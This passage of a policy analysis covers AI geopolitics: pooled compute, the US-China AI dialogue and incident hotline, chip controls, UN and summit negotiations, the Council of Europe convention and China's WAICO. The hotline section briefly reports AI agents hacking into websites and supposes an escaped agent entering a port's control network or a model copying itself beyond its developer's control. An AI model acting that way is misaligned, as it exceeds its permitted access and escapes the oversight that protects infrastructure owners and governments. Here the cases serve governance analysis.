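Several countries could pool their money. If ten governments each contributed as much as Britain, they could buy roughly 90,000 to 150,000 B300s, about as many chips as the Commission plans for one gigafactory. Canada and Germany formed a "Sovereign Tech Alliance" in February 2026, and in April the Canadian developer Cohere acquired Germany's Aleph Alpha, according to Tech Policy Press.

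The members would have to agree on where to put the machines, who pays and who gets priority. Priority would be hardest to settle, because a sudden loss of American services would make them all want the capacity at once. Bertuzzi reports that European capitals already disagree about how much to spend on reducing their dependence. Joint projects can also be slow. European governments approved Galileo's development in the early 2000s, and it did not offer its first services until December 2016. If a shared AI cluster took even a quarter of that time, chipmakers would release several generations of chips before it was finished.

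### Using more suppliers

A customer can sign contracts with two American cloud companies in case one fails, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security can give orders to both. To protect itself against a US government decision, the customer needs a supplier under another government or a model it already holds.

Open-weight models are the cheapest protection of this kind. CEPA argues that the June ban made them more attractive to European and Asian customers, who began looking for less erratic suppliers. But customers who switch give up some capability. In the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the leading American models completed 28.5. That gap would matter to a government that wanted a model to help find weaknesses in its own systems.

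Relying on Chinese models also creates a new dependence. Beijing cannot recall weights that users already have, but it can stop companies from releasing the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski say it might do so if, for example, someone misused Chinese models against Chinese interests. Washington could also press allies not to use Chinese models in sensitive work. Mistral's models avoid both problems and are a good choice for customers who do not need the most capable system.

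### Acting together

Middle powers would have more influence if they negotiated as a group. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together control most of the foreign chokepoints in the American AI supply chain. If they treated a cut-off of one as a cut-off of all, Washington would have to consider the risk to its own chip supply before cutting off any of them. Chatham House recommends a less confrontational approach, in which like-minded states spread their digital infrastructure among themselves so that nobody controls every layer. The EU concluded pacts with South Korea and Brazil in June 2026, just before the Anthropic order.

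But the four suppliers have different worries. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on American military support in their own region, and Taiwan in particular could hardly risk losing it over software licences. Their companies also compete with one another and want different things from Washington.

Washington can exploit these differences by making separate deals. Britain won access to new models in October by lobbying on its own, and the UAE negotiated its chip supply directly. Each government that gets an exception has less reason to support the others. The countries a coalition would need most are also the most likely to get exceptions, because they have the most to offer.

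A group could start with a smaller demand. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access, which might include notice before any withdrawal. Thirty days' notice would have given Anthropic time to fix the fault that led to the June order, since it resolved the matter with the government in less than three weeks. But Commerce would almost certainly insist on an exception for urgent threats to national security, and it cited national security as the reason for the June order.

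## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

China's talks with the United States have been about the dangers of AI, whereas American allies have bargained mainly over access to American models. The talks have produced modest results. The two governments have agreed to discuss risks, to open a channel for reporting serious incidents, and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. American officials say there was also a promise about other military decisions, but China has not confirmed it in writing. Only the agreement on nuclear weapons amounts to a political declaration, which is stronger than dialogue but weaker than a verified treaty.

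### Geneva and Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI risks. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and State Department sent officials who worked on technology, while a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese team. The two sides published separate accounts and no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry.

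Those restrictions were probably the main reason the talks stalled. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology controls, but China considered the controls part of the subject. The American election was also six months away, so neither government had much reason to put effort into talks that a new president might drop. No second round had taken place by the time Biden left office in January 2025.

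When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments wrote in their accounts of the meeting that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither is known to have planned otherwise, so the promise required them to give up little. It also didn't cover software that detects an attack or recommends a response. A leader with a few minutes to judge a computer's warning would still make the decision, but might have little other information.

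### The Beijing and Washington summits

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was largely about trade, and the two leaders chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) opens with their agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, later said the two countries should hold talks on AI as one way to build that relationship, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026).

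The talks began in September, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, then in their eighth round. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

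The summit ran from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces the full Chinese list. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the matching passage from the White House.

| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
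| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | "established" | "agree on the establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not on the list |

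The two versions are close enough that officials must have worked from a common draft. The only real disagreement is over the name. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, and he wrote that Xi seemed to like his alternative, "SI". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and it still writes "AI". Many researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, so a channel for "SI incidents" could in theory exclude an accident with an ordinary model. That reading is unlikely because the White House applies its term to all AI, but the two governments have not written down a definition of either term.

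According to the Chinese list, the two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This commitment is separate from the AI channel. The list does not include chips or export controls.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

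He was also more precise about the incident channel than the September lists were. According to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), which cites the official text of the speech, he said each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. That puts the duty on the country where the developer is based. This works for a laboratory that loses control of an experimental system, but it is much less clear how it would apply to a Chinese open-weight model that someone in a third country has downloaded and altered.

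Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions of the rule. The broad version is that humans should "always be involved" in any military decision that AI makes, and the narrow version is that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The US and Chinese navies both have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. If such a gun counts as AI, it would break the broad version but probably not the narrow one.

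Neither version appears in a published document. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander could satisfy the American version by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike.

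On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint "declaration toward peace" that does not mention AI. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists its contents as United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and the old vow that nuclear war must never be fought. Russia would have had to accept any sentence on military AI, which may be why nobody added one.

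Bessent's account may well be accurate, since China had already accepted the narrower statement on nuclear weapons in Lima. But both governments put the Lima statement in writing, so an American official could quote China's own words to Beijing. If a Chinese officer deployed an autonomous weapon, American officials would have only Bessent's account to cite.

### The November exchange and the Miami summit

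The September lists had included a promise of another exchange in November. Some reporters expected the Shenzhen meeting to be that exchange, but preparations for a separate one continued. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the two sides had confirmed the date as 27 November and were settling the agenda and participants through the trade consultations. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese business magazine Caixin dated 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, still treated the next round as upcoming.

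It is uncertain whether officials met on the 27th. Neither government seems to have published an account of a meeting by early December. Officials may have met quietly, since they often hold preparatory talks without a statement, or they may have missed the date. China's foreign ministry had said little about the schedule from the start. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and at what level, ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

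Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the Group of Twenty (G20) summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said in early December that Xi would attend, as AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports. The issues left over from Shenzhen mostly concern tariffs, including cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce. The summit's main subjects include new technologies, deregulation and energy security, according to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* (2026). Neither government has announced an AI document for Miami. A written version of the Shenzhen understanding would be the easiest to add, because Bessent says both presidents have already accepted that understanding.

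### Where each government stands on slowing AI

Neither president has asked the other to slow AI development. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. It also reports that Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. A government can promise such control without slowing development.

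Trump had earlier objected that new guardrails might cause the United States to lose its lead in AI, but his tone had shifted by November. After Shenzhen he said that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, but he did not describe any. Bessent repeated on 20 November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

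The American government is also wary of where talks might lead. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, supports dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On the Chinese side, by contrast, Guo called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors on 13 November that the two countries should expand their dialogue on AI and stop overusing security as a justification for restrictions, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Wang's remark was partly a complaint about chips. Beijing has its own reason not to propose a rule that slows both countries equally, because it would keep China behind while its companies are catching up.

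### What the agreements leave out

The September lists contain three sentences each on the dialogue and the channel. Some of the gaps are details that officials could settle in a few meetings, but neither government has shown any wish to discuss the others.

- **The meaning of "incident".** Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which events would be serious enough for the channel. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* suggests a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in and a market crash as candidates. Each would involve different officials.
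- **What a report must contain.** There is no deadline, no list of facts to share and no consequence for staying silent.
- **Who answers.** Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated the channel, but neither runs a cyber defence agency or an army.
- **Limits on training.** No text mentions the size of training runs, the number of chips or the capabilities of a model.
- **Inspection.** Neither government has offered the other a way to check anything, including the promise on nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* makes the same complaint about the Shenzhen understanding.

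Chinese commentators have suggested how to fill some of the gaps. A person on the Chinese negotiating side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September and that the two countries meant to take up specific questions in November. The account's article, republished by Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposes starting with shared grades of risk, so that both sides mean the same thing by a "major" risk. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Abiri thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods would be a first step towards that, but it would not commit anyone to using those methods.

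### Lessons from earlier hotlines

People in Washington have compared the AI channel with the Cold War "red telephone". The original hotline carried text and was meant to speed up communication. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum the following June and had a teletype link working by the end of August 1963. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave translators and advisers time to read a message carefully before anyone replied.

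The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and American aircraft took off from a carrier to help it. Soviet commanders could have mistaken those aircraft for an American attack on Egypt, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where they were going and why.

An AI channel could be useful in the same way, because a break-in by a runaway agent may look exactly like a deliberate one. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asks what would happen if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would assure the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack.

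Suppose an experimental agent from a Chinese laboratory enters the control network of an American port, and the port's engineers see commands coming from a Chinese address. If Beijing has already sent a warning with the time the agent escaped, the addresses it is using and the way to block it, the engineers can shut it out, and American officials have some reason to believe the escape was an accident. If Beijing first sends this information two days later, after the port has closed and Washington has asked for an explanation, it will look like an excuse.

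The example also raises a problem that the nuclear hotline did not have. Governments owned the warheads and aircraft, so their own officers could tell them what had gone wrong, whereas a private company owns the AI agent and keeps the records of what it did. Beijing cannot warn Washington about an escape that the company has not noticed or has decided to hide. An international channel therefore depends on domestic rules that make companies report escapes to their own governments quickly.

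A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministers signed an agreement on consultations about safety at sea, and that year the two countries also agreed on a line between their presidents. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, for hours American officials could not get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials tend to see communication as a result of good relations and suspend it in protest, while American officials want it most when relations are bad. If Beijing applied its usual practice to an AI channel, the channel would be most likely to fail during the kind of crisis it was set up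 to handle.

The military consultations that began in 1998 have nevertheless continued, with interruptions. Officers held their annual meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, while the presidents were in Shenzhen, and assessed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. United Daily News' *與川習會同時 美中舉行海上軍事安全磋商* (2026) adds that defence officials had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication and additional channels. These meetings have an agreed code of conduct, which the AI channel does not yet have.

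A channel also cannot make the other side honest. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk centres for messages about cyber incidents. In October 2016 American officials used that system to warn Russia about interference in the presidential election. The warning got through, but Moscow denied responsibility and stolen emails continued to appear.

An agreement that starts out vague can be made more specific later. The 1963 memorandum specified little about what the American and Soviet governments should send each other. In 1971, a further agreement required each to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI version might cover a model that copies itself outside its developer's control, or an agent that gains access to critical infrastructure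 in the other country. But these incidents would be harder to identify than a detonation, because people can argue for weeks about whether a model was out of control.

### Have chip controls helped or hindered the talks?

The United States announced its rule on rented computing on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, and neither did its September list. Supporters and critics of the controls can both cite these events in support of their views.

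Supporters can argue that pressure led Beijing to negotiate, and a 2015 promise on hacking is a good precedent. That summer, American officials made it known that they were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from hacking. Shortly before Xi's state visit in September, a senior Chinese security official flew to Washington, and Xi then promised that his government would not steal trade secrets for its companies. The security firm FireEye later recorded a large fall in such break-ins, although the fall had begun before the promise. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Even so, the threat of sanctions seems to have produced a commitment that was useful for a time.

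In 2015, however, China knew what it had to do to avoid sanctions, whereas the chip controls came with no such demand. Beijing also needed little persuading to talk, since Wang Yi and the foreign ministry were asking for more dialogue. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks. If he is right, the controls may have done more to make Washington willing to talk than to persuade Beijing.

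The offer of chips has not achieved much either. China has ordered few H200s, as Bessent acknowledged after Shenzhen. Trump has said Washington is discussing sales of older chips with Beijing. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry on 23 November whether that was true, Guo Jiakun replied only that China had already stated its position on export controls, according to etnet's *特朗普稱只會向中國賣舊款芯片* (2026).

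Critics of the controls say that they have narrowed what the two countries can discuss. The only meeting under Biden, in Geneva, supports this view, because part of it was spent on a dispute about chips. There is also reason to expect the problem to continue. If China disclosed its accelerators under a limit on AI training, Washington could use the information to close the routes by which Chinese companies get them. Similarly, if a Chinese laboratory reporting an incident told its government where an escaped model had been running, it might also reveal that it was renting restricted chips in Malaysia. The government would then have to choose between warning Washington and protecting the company.

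However, the controls cannot explain everything missing from the agenda. The September lists already contained little two months before the new rule. Trump wanted to leave AI where it was, and Kratsios would have opposed any limits that looked like global governance even without the controls. The controls probably removed some options that American policy would have ruled out anyway.

A third view is that the talks and the controls run on separate tracks. Bessent takes it himself, saying that the understanding on military AI has "nothing to do with competition". The dates give him some support:

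| New chip controls | Nearest AI understanding | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | 15 November 2023, agreement to hold talks | 29 days |
| 2 December 2024 | 16 November 2024, statement on nuclear weapons | 16 days |
| 16 November 2026 | 19 November 2026, Shenzhen understanding | 3 days |

The first and third understandings show that new controls do not make agreement impossible. If China agreed in the hope of avoiding controls, it should have learned from those issued in December 2024 that agreeing does not prevent them. The pattern may be partly due to the calendar, since the leaders often meet around the APEC summit in November and the Commerce Department has issued several of its largest chip rules in the autumn. The three cases also don't show what the governments might have agreed to without the controls.

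But the same people work on both tracks. Bessent leads the AI dialogue for the United States, and his department was also behind the November rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Chinese commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the AI dialogue is also part of the trade consultations. He Lifeng could raise chips with Bessent in the next session, or postpone the AI talks in retaliation for a trade measure. Either government could therefore end the separation between the two tracks at short notice.

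It still fits the record best, probably because the agreements so far have required little of either country. Neither gave up a chip, a training run or a weapon, so neither needed an incentive or a threat. A limit on training would require much more, and neither government is known to have asked the other for one, so these talks have not yet tested whether an offer of chips could secure it.

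## Negotiations at the United Nations, at summits and within blocs

The United States and China discuss AI in their own talks, in forums with dozens of other governments, and among all 193 members of the United Nations. The way a forum adopts a text largely determines how strict the text can be.

| Forum | How it adopts a text | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| UN arms conference in Geneva | Consensus, so any government can block | Wording that the least willing government accepts |
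| UN General Assembly | Majority vote, or no vote if nobody asks for one | Recommendations without legal force |
| AI summits and military AI conferences | Each government chooses whether to sign | Voluntary promises, often without a major power |
| Council of Europe | Negotiation within a limited group, then ratification | A binding treaty for the states that join |

### Consensus in the autonomous weapons talks

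An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have spent 13 years discussing whether to restrict such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already covers mines and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that some of these weapons do not use AI, and that whoever activates one may not know what it will hit or when.

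The treaty's members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. According to a Guardian report relayed by LB.ua, more than 100 states wanted a treaty, but Russia dragged out the talks and the United States opposed binding rules.

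Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The experts now have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), but she was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how members carry out the existing convention.

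A month earlier, 163 states had voted in a General Assembly committee for negotiating an instrument. The opponents are therefore a small minority, and they can decide the outcome only because of the consensus rule. The United States supported the Assembly's resolutions on these weapons in 2023 and 2024 but voted against the one in 2025.

The majority could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons in another forum. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and five days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. In 1997 governments frustrated with the weapons convention wrote a ban on anti-personnel mines outside it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, and in 2025 five European members that feared a Russian attack announced that they would leave. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could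 gain the support of most governments without binding the countries that lead in building the weapons.

Control over chips offers no easy substitute for such a treaty, because a drone can recognise targets without the best accelerators.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments give up little by supporting General Assembly resolutions on AI. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. Neither went to a vote, and each country co-sponsored the other's text.

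In August 2025 the Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, again without a vote. But when the Assembly voted to appoint the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States objected, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition.

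The panel published its first report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the panel's finding that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The panel attributes the gap between countries to unequal access to AI and unequal capacity to influence its development. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

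The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Every UN member could attend, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

More than 1,500 written submissions preceded the meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the other groups, which included companies and civil society, put safety first. Capacity-building can also serve safety, since a country needs skilled people and some computing power to test a model. But a government that ranks capacity first may be unwilling to give up much of it for a safety rule.

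The Dialogue's mandate is to discuss cooperation, share practices and help close digital divides, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The Geneva session ended with a summary by its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. A chairs' summary can include calls for more investment in computing power because it does not require governments to fund that investment.

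Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that the Dialogue cannot constrain the United States or China but could make other countries' rules more compatible. Costa Rica proposed a minimum level of compatibility by 2027, which could include shared terms, comparable risk grades, and incident reports that other governments can use. The American and Chinese governments have not yet agreed on what counts as an incident for their own channel, so UN definitions could help them too. Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so it may not have long to produce these definitions.

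### The AI summits

Britain began a separate series of summits in 2023 to discuss the risks of the most capable models. The host drafts a declaration, and each government decides whether to endorse it.

| Summit | Main subject of the text | Support | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Shared understanding of risks, including catastrophic ones | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None |
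| Seoul, May 2024 | Identifying the point at which a model's risks become severe | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access to AI and its benefits | 88 countries and organisations at first, including the United States and China | None of the leading AI powers |

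The United States and China both signed general texts at the Bletchley and New Delhi summits. The ministers' statement in Seoul came closest to setting a technical limit, because it envisaged thresholds beyond which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the statement. However, the Chinese developer Zhipu joined 15 other companies in promising to publish safety plans, so a summit can sometimes get a commitment from a company even when its government does not sign.

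The refusals to sign the Paris summit statement are harder to attribute to its demands, since it required nothing specific. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

By the New Delhi summit, the subject had shifted from catastrophic risk towards access to AI. The declaration took note of a voluntary charter on spreading AI resources more widely. This suited both developing countries and Washington, which could support wider use of AI, preferably American AI, without accepting a regulator. The growing number of signatures therefore reflects an easier subject as much as growing agreement.

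### Declarations on military AI

Support for declarations on military AI has fallen. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military use at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number accepted a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The United States and China did not.

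The A Coruña text contained 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible rules but did not want to restrain themselves while their adversaries pressed ahead.

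The United States had also issued its own declaration on military AI in 2023, which received more than 50 endorsements, but China and Russia did not endorse it. A state can use such a declaration to coordinate with friendly states, but their restraint worries it least. Nine months after A Coruña, Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military AI. If his account is right, the two governments agreed bilaterally to a principle much like one they had declined to sign alongside 35 other countries, perhaps because neither would be bound unless the other was.

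### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024 and was the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. The first signatories included the EU, Britain, Israel and the United States. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. Russia had lost its membership of the Council in 2022, and China took no part in the talks.

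The convention requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, for instance by assessing risks and giving people a way to complain. It comes into force after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU join in full, and attached the treaty's text in *ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The United States signed the convention under President Biden but has not ratified it.

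Even this friendly group weakened the text to keep its members together. National defence is outside the treaty, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Each government may also choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or address those companies' activities through other measures, an option the United States had sought. The treaty is binding and parties must report on what they have done, but nobody inspects data centres or counts chips. It also leaves out most of what the United States and China worry about in each other's AI.

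### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has responded to the American and European groupings with one of its own. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Asia Times reports Chinese commentary about new partnerships with 28 nations, apparently the signatories other than China.

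SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists WAICO's founders, including Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa, Ethiopia and Serbia. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that membership had reached 38 by mid-August. No G7 or EU country had signed. WAICO operates outside the UN system, but its founding agreement includes a promise to support the UN, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

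A council of members will make WAICO's decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. Its three priorities are building capacity, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN. None of the three would limit AI development. The organisation is still being set up. In November 2026, China became the first member to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and Vesti.ru reports that the Russian government accepted it later that month.

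President Xi announced specific help when he opened the Shanghai conference the day after the signing. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's official account, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), describes the first three offers below. The fourth comes from Chinese companies.

| Offer | For whom | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years | Developing countries | None announced |
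| Centres for applying AI | Six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | None announced |
| MAZU, a weather-warning system | 30 countries | Use of one finished system |
| Open-weight models | Anyone able to download and run them | The user must supply it |

The training offer is small. If all the places went to WAICO's 37 other members, each would get about 27 a year. China's planning agency also published an action plan that includes computing among eight areas of cooperation, but Beijing does not appear to have promised any quantity of chips or computing time. It has little to spare while Huawei cannot meet demand at home. Li called the shortage of chips and computing power a bottleneck when he proposed the organisation, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*.

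The Chinese models are worth more than the training places. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out around the time of the Shanghai conference, ranked third on a leading index and cost far less to run than its American rivals.

But governments still need hardware to run a free model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so storing them at 4 bits each takes 1.4 terabytes of memory. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips hold only about 1.1 terabytes. Eight B300s hold about 2.3 terabytes, and a server with eight of them costs around $1 million in the United States. A government could afford one server to run the model for its researchers, but serving millions of citizens would take many more. China's most attractive offer, free models, may therefore increase demand for American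 chips.

Beijing may also restrict the offer. Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models, according to a Financial Times report cited by Chatham House. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China gives a commercial reason for doubt: developers will need more revenue as models become more expensive to train, and it is hard to charge for something anyone can copy.

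Experts disagree about what WAICO is for. People in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought it was mostly for show, partly because they counted few African participants. The criticism about African participation is weak, as ten of the 29 founders are African. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO mostly combines work China was already doing with individual countries. She expects it to help China less by writing rules than by spreading Chinese systems and building a group of governments that support China's positions at the UN.

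### Washington's objection to global rules

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In line with this position, the administration voted against the scientific panel and used Pax Silica to offer partners technology and investment instead of a common regulator.

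Washington does want influence over other countries' AI, however. Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world", as quoted in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). American companies' large market share lets the United States do this without a treaty. China, with fewer chips to sell and more friends among developing countries, has more to gain from institutions in which every government has a vote.

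By August the State Department had drafted a letter asking the 35 signatories of the June statement on AI opportunity to choose between the two camps. According to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, the draft ruled out combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent. Outlook Business' *China Or US?* adds that the letter did not mention China by name.

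The threat is awkward because neither group demands much of its members. Kazakhstan can attend meetings in Shanghai and still protect American technology. The United States would have a stronger case if WAICO required members to use Chinese systems or share what they learned about American ones, but its published aims include neither.

### Does political support follow the supply of compute?

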